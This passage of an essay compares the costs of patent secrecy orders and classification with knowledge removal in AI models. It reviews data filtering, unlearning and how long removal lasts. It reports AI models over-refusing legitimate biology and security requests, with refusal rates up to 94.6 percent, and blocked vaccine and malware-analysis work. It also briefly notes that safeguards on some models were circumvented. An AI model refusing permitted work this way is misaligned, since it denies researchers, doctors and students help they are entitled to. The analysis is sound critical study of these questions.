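Patents did not list citations until 1947, so Gross also tracked new vocabulary. He found 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and counted how often later titles used them. Among non-contractors, words from secret 1940 patents appeared about 63 percent less often than words from patents that reviewers had left open, while words from secret 1944 patents appeared more than twice as often. The analysis covers only 561 words and cannot compare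 patents within the same class, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Most of the lost citations would have come from patents filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of related work but not to have abandoned these lines of research for good.

### Firms that left the field

A firm whose patent applications are repeatedly ordered secret may decide to work on something else. To test this, Gross recorded whether each patent owner filed at least one patent in a given technology category during five-year periods before and after the war. He related this to the share of the owner's wartime applications in the category that were ordered secret, allowing for lasting differences between owners and general changes over time. He included only owners with an earlier patent in the category and at least one secrecy order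 there, so he compared heavily affected owners with lightly affected ones.

Relative to their prewar records, patent owners with three-quarters of their applications in a category under secrecy orders were about 13 percentage points less likely to patent in that category in 1946–1950 than owners with one-quarter under orders. The difference was 15 points in the early 1950s and 12 points in the late 1950s. Among owners with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the difference was more than 33 points just after the war. Large owners and government contractors showed no clear effect. Some owners stopped patenting altogether, especially those that had worked in only one technology.

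The small owners that secrecy later hit hardest were already becoming less likely to patent in the late 1930s, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Part of their postwar decline may therefore reflect that earlier trend rather than secrecy.

Owners could also have kept inventing but protected their work as trade secrets. Officials meeting in August 1945 worried that a peacetime program would push inventors to do this. Gross thinks a change in research is more likely, because large firms, which can rely on trade secrets more easily, reacted least. That is a reasonable inference, but his data cover only patents. Firms that moved their research elsewhere may also have invented as much as before. The patent classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, which suggests that the total loss may have been limited. However, Gross had no clean comparison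 group to test this.

### Products kept off the market

Gross also looked for evidence that secrecy kept inventions from being sold. He searched the catalogs of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. A typical catalog contained about 10 percent of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that the gap had disappeared by 1949.

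This evidence suggests a delay of a few years rather than a permanent loss, but it covers only Du Pont. Other firms may have sold substitutes in the meantime, so customers may have lost less than Du Pont did.

### Whether the secrets stayed out of view

Gross used the same new words to test whether the orders kept technology out of public view. For each year from 1935 to 1955, he measured how often words from secret and open patent titles appeared in the full text of other patents and in the millions of volumes scanned by Google Books. He left out words that had already been common. His equation compares each word's use with its use in 1935, which accounts for some words being more common than others.

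Before 1945, the use of words from secret patents rose no faster than the use of words from open ones. In 1945, the use of words from secret patents jumped in both collections and stayed higher for at least ten years. The use of words from patents that reviewers had considered and left open did not jump in the books. The timing suggests that secret technology reached the public when the restrictions ended.

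The orders were only partly responsible, since the government was also classifying its own research and censoring war news. The test also measures only what appeared in print, so it could not have detected a spy such as Klaus Fuchs, whose reports to Moscow did not appear in American books. Still, a granted patent is a set of instructions that anyone can buy, so the orders did close one easy route to the enemy. In the formula from the first section, they lowered the chance that an adversary would get the information by reading, but nobody knows how much they lowered the overall chance.

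### Secrecy orders from 1982 to 2000

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders under the 1951 Act, mostly in peacetime. They started with 2,542 patents that had been under an order, filed between 1982 and 2000. Since nobody can cite a secret patent, they looked at the older patents that each secret patent had built on. If secrecy breaks a chain of invention, the older patents should attract fewer new citations while the next link is missing.

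They paired these older patents with others from the same class and year that had received the same number of citations up to the date of the order. The two groups were meant to differ only in whether a secret patent or an open one had built on them. The main analysis covers orders that lasted more than three years, with 505 patents in the first group and 1,244 in the second.

The first group received 1.35 fewer citations while the order was in force, or 41 percent of the average of 3.31. Extending the count to five years after publication raised the shortfall to 45 percent. A statistical model better suited to counts gave smaller shortfalls of 29 and 33 percent. The number of patents with similar text was also lower. Orders that lasted less than a year, and so ended before the patent would have been published anyway, showed no effect, which suggests that being chosen for secrecy did not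 by itself predict fewer citations.

This check can't rule out every difference between short and long orders. Agencies probably renew an order when an invention stays militarily important and has few civilian uses, and such an invention might attract little further work even if it were public. The loss was also only slightly larger for orders of at least six years (43 percent) than for orders of at least three (41 percent), whereas one would expect a longer interruption to do noticeably more harm.

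The results broadly support Gross's, with the advantage that they do not come from a world war. The headline figures, 15 percent for Gross and about 40 percent for de Rassenfosse and colleagues, are not directly comparable because Gross's concerns whether a patent was cited at all. When he counted citations instead, secret patents from 1945 received about 1.65 times as many as those from 1940, so the earlier ones received about 39 percent fewer. The close match is partly a coincidence, because Gross measured citations to the secret patents and de Rassenfosse and colleagues measured citations to their predecessors.

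### Earlier and wider publication

Other economists have studied the opposite change, in which technical information becomes public sooner. Until late 2000, the United States did not publish a patent application until it granted the patent. A 1999 law required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate that this brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. They compared American patents with patents on the same inventions in Europe, where the rules had not changed, and found that the American patents received more citations, and sooner. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications.

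The law affected firms most in fields where patents had taken longest to appear. Hegde and colleagues found in their working paper that firms raised research spending by 4 percent for each standard deviation of extra delay. *Patent publication and innovation*, a CEPR summary by the same economists, reports that 26 Nobel laureates had opposed early publication, arguing that it would discourage invention. The average result contradicts the laureates, but it could hide losses among small firms, whose larger rivals could now read about their inventions before the patents were granted.

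The effect also depends on who reads the patents. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, confirmed that citations rose after the law but found them as geographically concentrated as before. They concluded that the new information mostly reached people who were already following the subject. A result from the secrecy orders seems to conflict with this. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no clear loss among inventors within 500 kilometers of the older patent's owner but a large one farther away, and took this as evidence that distant inventors depend on published patents. However, a secrecy order also stops the inventor from giving talks, writing papers and selling the product, and losing those may have affected distant inventors more than losing the patent.

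Access matters as well as timing. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite research showing that local patenting rose where the patent office opened regional patent libraries between 1975 and 1997. Together, these studies are good evidence that published technical information has some effect. But they measure small improvements in access to information that was already going to become public, and a secrecy order is a much harsher restriction.

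### From the cost of secrecy to the cost of excess

None of these economists estimated the cost of overclassification. Gross's 15 percent is an average across radar sets that the government had strong reason to hide and chemicals that it may not have needed to hide. Losing some follow-on inventions could have been justified for the radar sets but not for the chemicals. These studies measure part of C, the cost of secrecy in the formula, but nobody has put a value on the harm that the orders prevented.

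The surviving wartime review forms might allow a better test because they show each reviewer's recommendation. A historian could separate the inventions that every reviewer wanted secret from those that only one did. If the second group lost as many follow-on inventions as the first, the doubtful orders would have done as much harm as the clearly justified ones while probably protecting less. The votes would be an imperfect measure of doubt, since reviewers often deferred to one another, especially to the armed services. Gross did not attempt this comparison.

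The figures also apply only loosely to classified science. A secrecy order takes away the inventor's monopoly as well as hiding the information, and that loss may explain much of why firms left the affected fields. A government laboratory does not lose sales when its work becomes secret. But classification may do more harm than these studies suggest, because it can close a whole subject and keep cleared scientists from talking to each other, while a secrecy order hides one invention and leaves the rest of the field free to publish.

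The closest evidence on basic research comes from a boycott after the First World War, when Allied scientists cut off contact with colleagues in Germany and its former allies. In work that Gross describes, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that scientists then cited fewer foreign papers and produced less basic science. This resembles the harm that the Seitz Task Force feared, although the boycott divided scientists by nationality and did not hide particular results.

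Companies also choose secrecy for themselves. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite's 2026 study of American oil and gas drilling, *Keeping Invention Confidential*, examines how stronger legal protection changed firms' use of trade secrets for the chemicals they pump into wells. A firm keeps a formula secret because it expects to profit, whereas the government imposes a secrecy order on an inventor, so the losses that Gross measured are weak evidence about the effects of trade secrecy.

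## Experiments on broad and narrow knowledge removal in AI models

Economists who study patent secrecy have to infer what inventors would have done without it. AI researchers can make the comparison directly by training the same model twice, once with a subject in its data and once without, and measuring what else the second model does worse. So far they have mostly done this with small models, using harmless subjects such as medicine or Spanish in place of dangerous ones.

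Collateral loss depends on how much knowledge the developer tries to remove and how precisely the method removes it. A developer might try to remove only a few laboratory techniques but use a filter so crude that it deletes much of medicine, or try to remove all of medicine with a filter that leaves the rest of biology almost intact.

### A filter applied to a million documents

Suppose 1 percent of a million training documents are hazardous, and a filter catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It removes 9,500 hazardous documents and 49,500 harmless ones. About 84 percent of the removed documents are harmless because the training data has 99 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

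The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmless share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84 percent |
| Filter wrongly flags only 1 percent | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51 percent |
| Narrower target, only 0.1 percent of documents | 950 | 49,950 | 98 percent |
| Wider target, a whole subject of 50,000 documents that includes the hazardous ones | 9,500 | 85,500 | 90 percent |

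Narrowing the target does not reduce the number of harmless documents removed here, because the filter's mistakes cause all of those removals. A narrower target would preserve more harmless documents only if the filter were also more accurate.

The 5 percent of harmless documents lost by mistake would not be spread evenly across subjects. Suppose 50,000 of the harmless documents concern ordinary infectious diseases, and 40,000 of the 49,500 mistakes fall among them. The model would then lose 80 percent of those documents but only about 1 percent of the other harmless documents.

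### Wider and narrower filters on real data

In the largest of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To define the knowledge they wanted to remove, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024.

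The WMDP questions test harmless knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, so that researchers can measure the dangerous knowledge without publishing it. The biology questions cover areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology, and include the viral vectors that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. A removal target based on these questions is therefore broader than the dangerous knowledge.

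The team built a list of 6,178 technical terms from the papers behind the benchmark. The cruder filter dropped every document that contained at least two of the terms. The finer one sent those documents to a trained classifier, which let some of them through. The researchers could use either filter in the main stage of training and in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. A model that guessed at random would score about 25 percent on the hazard questions.

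| Main stage | Final stage | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, each answer rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 percent | 36.3 percent | 44.9 percent |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.4 percent | 24.4 percent | 43.2 percent |
| Keyword list | List and classifier | 34.0 percent | 26.8 percent | 44.8 percent |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 percent | 25.7 percent | 43.9 percent |

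Every filter lowered the hazard scores substantially. The results differed by only one to three points between filters, and chance could produce most of that difference on a test of 868 multiple-choice questions. In the final stage, the keyword list removed 9.4 percent of documents and the classifier removed about 5 percent. Keeping nearly half of the documents that the keyword list removed made no clear difference to the hazard scores.

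The team also made a much narrower filter by requiring the classifier to be more confident before it removed a document. That filter removed 0.94 percent of the documents in the main stage, compared with 8.42 percent for the keyword list. If the stricter classifier was roughly right, about 89 percent of what the keyword list removed was harmless, close to the share in the invented example. The estimate is rough because a strict classifier also misses hazardous documents. The researchers released a model trained with the narrow filter but left it out of their main tests, so the most informative comparison for judging narrow filtering is missing.

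The researchers printed random samples of what the classifier had removed in the final stage. They included a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short and a news report on oil prices and the Omicron variant. Those mistakes hardly matter, but the samples also included a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, and an article on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections. A model meant to help doctors would need such material.

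Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared narrow and broad filters more directly. They trained a small model (254 million parameters) on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The narrow filter dropped only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labeled as biology, about 4 percent of the text. The broad filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because those articles contain some biology.

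The broad filter made the model worse at biology, as intended, but also at the three neighboring subjects. The narrow filter did less damage to those subjects relative to the biology knowledge it removed. Both filtered models were slightly better at history, geography and culture than the unfiltered one, because the researchers kept the amount of training the same and more of it went to those subjects. A model's average score over all subjects can therefore rise even as it loses its knowledge of one field.

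### More precise tools

Filters usually keep or remove whole documents, although a hazardous passage may take up one paragraph of a long article. If 50 words of a 1,000-word article are hazardous, deleting the article also removes 950 harmless words. But keeping it could teach the model the hazardous material, because models learn from fragments. Researchers once found that a model trained on English documents had learned basic French from phrases quoted in them.

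In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in each document, then either left those tokens out of the training loss or replaced them with a blank.

When the researchers varied how much each filter removed, token filtering preserved more biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. At the largest model size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the usual computing. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on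 tests of biology, other sciences and the humanities.

This is good evidence that a developer can cleanly separate a broad subject from the rest of a model's knowledge. It is weaker evidence about narrow targets, because the experiment removed all of medicine. The medical test material included virology, so losing virology counted as a success. A developer worried about biological weapons would want to keep most of the medical knowledge this experiment removed.

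Precise labels are also expensive. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still work if they set it to flag more text and spent more on training. A developer who saves money on labels therefore has a reason to remove too much.

Shilov and colleagues tried another approach, which allows hazardous text in training but confines what the model learns from it to a small part of the network. They reserved one of every 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in each layer, and text labeled as biology could change only this reserved part. After training they set that part to zero, which removed most of the model's biology knowledge.

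The method tolerates missed documents better than filtering does. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The resulting model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. Once the network begins to store Spanish in the reserved part, unlabeled Spanish tends to go there too.

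This weakens one argument for a broad target. Developers widen a filter partly because they expect to miss hazardous documents, and they have less reason to do so if the method absorbs the ones they miss. On Wikipedia, the confined model lost more biology than either filter removed, and it kept more medicine and chemistry than the broad filter did. It needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing to reach the same general ability. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept because their models were orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones.

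A similar idea has worked for image generators. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, pointed out that an image generator also learns about light, shadow and materials from a photograph of a rifle. They split each caption into the forbidden object and everything else, and trained a separate branch of the network on the forbidden part. In their main test, they permitted 131 classes of dogs and related animals and treated the other 869 classes as forbidden.

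After the forbidden branch was removed, one type of model drew the requested permitted animal 91 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a model trained only on permitted images. The other type improved only from 80 to 81 percent, though its pictures were somewhat better and more varied. Both types drew almost no forbidden objects. Separating knowledge of rifles from knowledge of lighting is probably easier than separating knowledge of a dangerous laboratory method from the biology that explains it.

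### Unlearning and neighboring subjects

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model from the start, which is expensive, so much research has gone into unlearning. For biology, the WMDP researchers assembled 24,453 papers as the target for removal and 66,360 papers on general biology to represent what the model should keep. Their method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal signals when it processes the target papers and keeps them steady when it processes the others.

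RMU preserved most of a model's general biology knowledge but removed much of its virology knowledge. The choice of papers probably explains part of this loss. The researchers had used keywords to exclude the benchmark's topics from the second collection, so knowledge from harmless papers on those topics was not protected. As a result, the method treated vaccine research that shared the target's vocabulary much like the target itself.

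In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far such damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 removal targets of only 50 passages each. They applied three unlearning methods to two language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Their main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They also wrote quiz questions for one model and one method, gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the target passages.

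| Text tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Fall in quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The target passages | 5.0 times | 9.3 points |
| Other passages on the same subject | 3.5 times | 3.6 points |
| Passages on different subjects | 2.3 times | 2.9 points |

The damage shrinks with distance from the target but does not disappear. Quiz accuracy on passages about different subjects fell nearly a third as much as accuracy on the target, even though the target was just 50 passages, so unlearning a narrow target can still cause broad damage. The damage also depends on the method. Gradient ascent included nothing to protect other knowledge. The other two methods did much less collateral harm but also removed much less, raising perplexity on the target by at most 65 percent.

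Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before running any unlearning. They described each pair of target and test passages by features such as length, vocabulary and closeness in meaning, and trained a statistical model on the results. The best single predictor was the difference in meaning between the two sets of passages. The full model ranked the risks reasonably well even for subjects absent from its training data. Its rank correlations with the real damage (1 is a perfect ranking) were between 0.54 and 0.59 for one of the language models in one analysis, and as high as 0.93 in another. A developer could use such a forecast to choose between candidate targets but would still need to test afterward.

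### One subject, harmful and harmless uses

Distance in meaning does little to separate harmful from harmless uses of knowledge when both concern the same subject. For example, someone defending a network and someone attacking it both need to understand its weaknesses. The narrowest removal would target only the harmful use.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested whether unlearning can hit such a target. They assembled 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering, with one harmful and one harmless use in each pair. They trained four models on both halves, applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half, and had another AI model score the answers for harm and for helpfulness. They measured success by subtracting the harm score from the helpfulness score, and they call the result contextual separation. These are the results for one model with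 8 billion parameters.

| Version of the model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both uses | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| RMU, the best unlearning method here | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless uses and on refusing harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless uses only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent stopped the harmful answers mostly by ruining the model's answers in general. RMU kept much of the helpfulness but left about a third of the harm. The model that had never seen the harmful texts did far better than either, so a model can learn the harmless uses without the harmful ones. These methods are bad at separating the two after the model has learned both.

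When Kale and Harris unlearned fewer of the harmful texts, separation rose only slightly. Which concepts a method could separate depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the easiest concepts for one model and among the hardest for another, so a developer cannot assume that a target that works for one model will work for another. Within one family of models, RMU improved with size, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion.

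The benchmark leaves out catastrophic hazards such as bioterrorism, and its harmful examples mainly involve things such as fraud and disinformation. One AI model wrote the harmful texts and a newer one wrote the harmless texts, so the methods may have partly learned to distinguish two writing styles. If so, the real problem is harder than these scores suggest.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) presents a method designed for this case. The method records the model's internal activity as the model processes harmless questions close to the hazardous subject. The activity at each layer is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The method finds the directions in which the harmless arrows mostly point, then changes the model only in directions at right angles to those.

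Let the columns of V be the harmless directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The matrix P = I − VVᵀ removes the part of an arrow that lies along those directions. If the method multiplies every change to the model by P, an arrow that lies entirely along the harmless directions becomes zero before the change acts on it, so the layer's output for that question stays the same.

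By the same arithmetic, the more a hazardous use of knowledge overlaps with a harmless one, the less the method can remove without affecting the harmless use. In an invented two-dimensional example, harmless questions point along (1, 0) and a hazardous one along (0.8, 0.6). The projection leaves only the 0.6 component for the method to remove, which is 36 percent of the hazardous signal by squared length. If the hazardous question pointed along (0.98, 0.2), only 4 percent would be left to remove.

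The unevenness of Ronchetti's results fits this picture, though other differences between the models could also explain it. The method cut one model's rate of complying with harmful requests from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, but another's only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. A faster version lowered one model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 41.1 to 39.1 percent, which is very little removal, and another's from 38.4 to 31.5 percent. Accuracy on the matched harmless questions stayed at 99.6 percent or higher.

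The guarantee also covers only the directions of activity that the sample questions produced. By default, the method protects 95 percent of the variation in the harmless activity and leaves the other 5 percent exposed. Researchers often ask unusual questions, and the guarantee does not cover questions unlike those in the sample.

### Whether removal lasts

A model may keep a piece of knowledge even after a developer has deleted every document on a list. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate untraining, which cancels the effect of particular examples, from unlearning, which in their stricter sense removes the whole concept those examples represent. Most of the field uses one name for both.

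A model that recognizes shapes illustrates the difference between removing narrow and broad knowledge. The developer deletes one star and two circles from the training data and trains a new model on the rest. The new model fails to recognize the star because few other stars remain, but it still recognizes the circles because many others do. Deleting examples therefore removes rare knowledge, but not knowledge the model can still learn from the remaining data.

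Whether a developer can remove a dangerous biological fact on its own depends largely on whether it resembles the star or the circle. An odd experimental detail that appears in three papers is like the star, while a conclusion that follows from standard textbooks is like the circle. A developer could remove that conclusion only by taking out the textbooks as well, much as a government can't keep a law of nature secret for long. This is the best argument for a broad target, but it also implies that a broad target can be pointless if enough of the surrounding science stays in the model.

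The experiments mostly tested how durable the removal was by training the altered model further on text about the removed subject and measuring how quickly it regained its ability. In the Wikipedia study, Shilov and colleagues counted how many tokens of biology text each model needed to catch up with the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
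| Filter for biology only | 85 million |
| Filter for biology and three neighboring subjects | 92 million |
| Biology confined to a removable part | 92 million |

In this experiment, filtering the knowledge out from the start made its removal more than six times as durable as unlearning it later. Widening the filter from one subject to four added only about 8 percent more durability, and the model lost much of its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science. The models were small, however, and the "narrow" target was the whole of biology.

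O'Brien and colleagues found the same advantage for filtering in their larger models. The filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. So a user who adapts a model for office work could undo unlearning by accident.

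The paper notes that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. It suggests that assembling good text on a truly dangerous subject would be harder, since the WMDP project cost more than $200,000, but it does not test this. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information supplied with a question, and they did well on questions that included a passage containing the answer.

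Compressing an unlearned model can also restore the removed knowledge. Developers commonly store each parameter less precisely to reduce running costs. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that after this step, models that had unlearned hazardous biology by gradient-based methods regained roughly 5 to 7 percentage points on the WMDP questions. Those methods make tiny changes to billions of parameters, and rounding erases the changes. The methods whose effects survived compression had barely changed the model, lowering its hazard score by 1.6 points on average.

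Their own method concentrates larger changes in about 3 percent of the parameters. The model's hazard score fell by another 4 points after compression, and its general knowledge score stayed within 3 points of the original model's. Focusing the changes on the parts of the network that hold the knowledge therefore seems to help the removal last, though the evidence so far comes from the people who designed the method.

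These results may not hold for much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Shilov and colleagues worry about the documents a filter misses, and cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behavior stays about the same regardless of model size. A filter that misses 500 hazardous documents in a million would miss 500,000 in a billion. The finding and the worry are compatible, since a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one while still getting better at the filtered subject. A very capable model might also work out a missing fact by reasoning from what it still knows, which these small models could hardly do.

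### What the scores cannot show about research

Most of the evidence that removal did little collateral harm comes from multiple-choice exams, usually MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Suppose a model scored 45 percent in every subject, then lost all its knowledge of one and scored 25 percent there by guessing. If every subject counts equally, its average would fall by 20 ÷ 57, or about a third of a percentage point. A researcher in that subject would notice the loss at once, but it would be easy to miss in the average.

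A modest loss in a single subject would be hard to detect. With 100 questions on the subject and a score near 45 percent, chance alone typically moves the score by about 5 points.

Evaluations of knowledge removal are most likely to omit the subjects closest to the target. O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology knowledge with the high school and college biology sections of the exam, but left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap heavily with the hazard questions. That was reasonable for their purpose, since they could not tell whether a lower virology score meant success or damage. But a virologist who wants to know what useful knowledge the filter removed would look first at the virology score.

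Models can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answer choices without the questions, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 items. The team dropped those items from its multiple-choice test. Similar flaws in general exams could hide a model's loss of knowledge.

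Su and colleagues' results also raise the question of what exams miss. Unlearning more than doubled perplexity on passages about different subjects, but quiz accuracy on those subjects fell by only 2.9 points. Either the extra perplexity hardly matters to someone using the model, or the quiz missed much of the damage. Su and colleagues cite Myeongseob Ko and colleagues (2025), who found that models can still score well on standard exams after unlearning has badly corrupted their knowledge.

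Even a perfect exam would mainly test recall. A scientist might use a model to notice that two fields have the same problem, find the flaw in an experiment or suggest a cause nobody had considered. These uses depend on connections between subjects, which are damaged when the removal target is broad. The paper on Crohn's disease that the classifier deleted may not help a model answer any exam question, but it could matter to someone asking whether a virus causes the disease.

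The models in these experiments were also too weak to have much research value to lose. O'Brien and colleagues' model scored only 45 percent on the general exam before any filtering, so the finding that filtering barely harmed it is weak evidence about models that can do a scientist's work. A better test would train capable models with no filter, a narrow filter or a broad filter, and have virologists and vaccine designers use them on real problems without knowing which was which. This would be expensive, since the computing contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs came to $476,000 and their models were far too small for such a test.

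## How far the classification record applies to AI models

The history of government secrecy suggests that developers should keep their removal targets for AI models narrow. Broad classification slowed research and did not protect core secrets any better. A removal target resembles a classification category because in both cases someone marks out a subject and withholds everything within it.

### Testing the premises

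The premise about research has the best support, which comes from the studies of patent secrecy orders. However, these studies don't show how much a government would gain by narrowing its categories.

The premise about core secrets is weaker, because there is too little evidence on dilution to show an effect in either direction. This is a reason to doubt the benefits of breadth, but not a reason to expect a narrower target to make an AI model safer.

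Secrecy about basic research may also have been useful at least once. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which favors classifying some AI research, cites Quist's account of graphite. In 1940 American physicists found that pure graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and they did not publish the result. German physicists tested less pure graphite, judged it unsuitable and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Quist thought the German program might have gone quite differently if its physicists had known the American result. This is evidence against the Seitz Task Force's rule that research should stay open, but the secret was a single measurement, so it does not support classifying broad categories of research.

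Among classification categories, Restricted Data most closely resembles the removal target of a data filter, because the law also defines it by subject. A Physics World review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy notes that the definition was extremely far-reaching. The Atomic Energy Commission was likely to put American scientists' work off limits if they strayed into the subject unwittingly. A data filter can similarly remove a study of hepatitis B patients because its wording matches the target, without anyone asking whether the study could do harm.

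### Who has made the comparison in print

Most authors who compare AI with nuclear secrecy want more restriction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Restricted Data as a precedent for controlling research on AI algorithms and chips. It proposes a research controls division that would do for AI what the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, does for nuclear secrets. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* calls the Atomic Energy Act "a ready precedent". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, is more tentative and lists the Invention Secrecy Act and the "born secret" doctrine among precedents that still need to be reviewed for lessons.

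*Restricting dangerous research* examines past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys authors who look to the early nuclear age for guidance, and notes that they do so partly to widen the range of policies people will consider.

These works mainly concern what people may learn about building AI, rather than what an AI model may know. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* comes closer to the second question, suggesting that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from a model's weights (its internal parameters), the weights might be Restricted Data. If the developer can stop the model from revealing the secrets, perhaps only its outputs would be Restricted Data. *Forbidden Science* (2025), a test of when models refuse scientific questions, warns that data from safety testing can reveal sensitive patterns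 when combined, and compares this to the rule that lets officials classify a compilation of open facts.

The step from the harms of overclassification to how wide a removal target should be is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence, not an established finding.

### Harm to neighboring work

Companies mostly restrict their models by using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to screen requests and answers. The knowledge stays in the model. The closest commercial case to knowledge removal is probably Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. According to the security blogger jcmunera, the company said it had experimented with reducing the model's cybersecurity abilities during training. Evidence from deployed products therefore mainly concerns blocked requests. It shows who loses when a developer blocks requests broadly, although a developer can lift a block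 much more easily than it can restore removed knowledge.

Scientists and security workers have described such losses. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a Nigerian researcher who had used three AI systems to help design a Lassa fever vaccine asks what happens when safeguards also restrict work meant to prevent disease. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an immunology student in the United States wrote that the limits affected half of the student's work. When a writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help analyze malware that steals Claude Code users' credentials, the safeguards blocked the request.

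People who get good answers rarely write about it, so these complaints don't show how common the problem is. Benchmarks give a better idea. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, uses 47 sets of three biology prompts, and the prompts in each set share the same task and differ only in risk. In May 2026 the researchers gave the prompts to 19 leading models, which refused between 0.1 and 94.6 percent of them. Three of the models failed to refuse even a separate group of prompts that the researchers thought every model should refuse.

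The spread is about as wide as the range of estimates of overclassification, from 1 to 99 percent, and probably has a similar cause. Developers disagree about where harmless biology ends, much as officials disagree about what could damage national security. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a policy of declining when in doubt, which hinders doctors, students and researchers, and a policy of trusting most users, which risks giving dangerous knowledge to anyone who asks.

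### Blame for leaks

An official who classifies documents risks more by releasing a secret than by withholding harmless information, and AI developers face a similar imbalance. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* reports that the US government found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The government lifted its export ban on the models amid reports that the company had added further protections. No government has imposed a comparable penalty on a company for blocking a vaccine designer.

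Unlike government agencies, companies can lose frustrated customers, which gives them a reason to correct excessive restrictions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all biology requests blocked. An executive told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch, so some legitimate security work might also get diverted. Within two months, Anthropic had loosened the biology safeguards considerably. But commercial pressure works best for large groups of customers, such as people asking about their blood tests, and less well for small ones, such as virologists.

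### Restrictions that users cannot see

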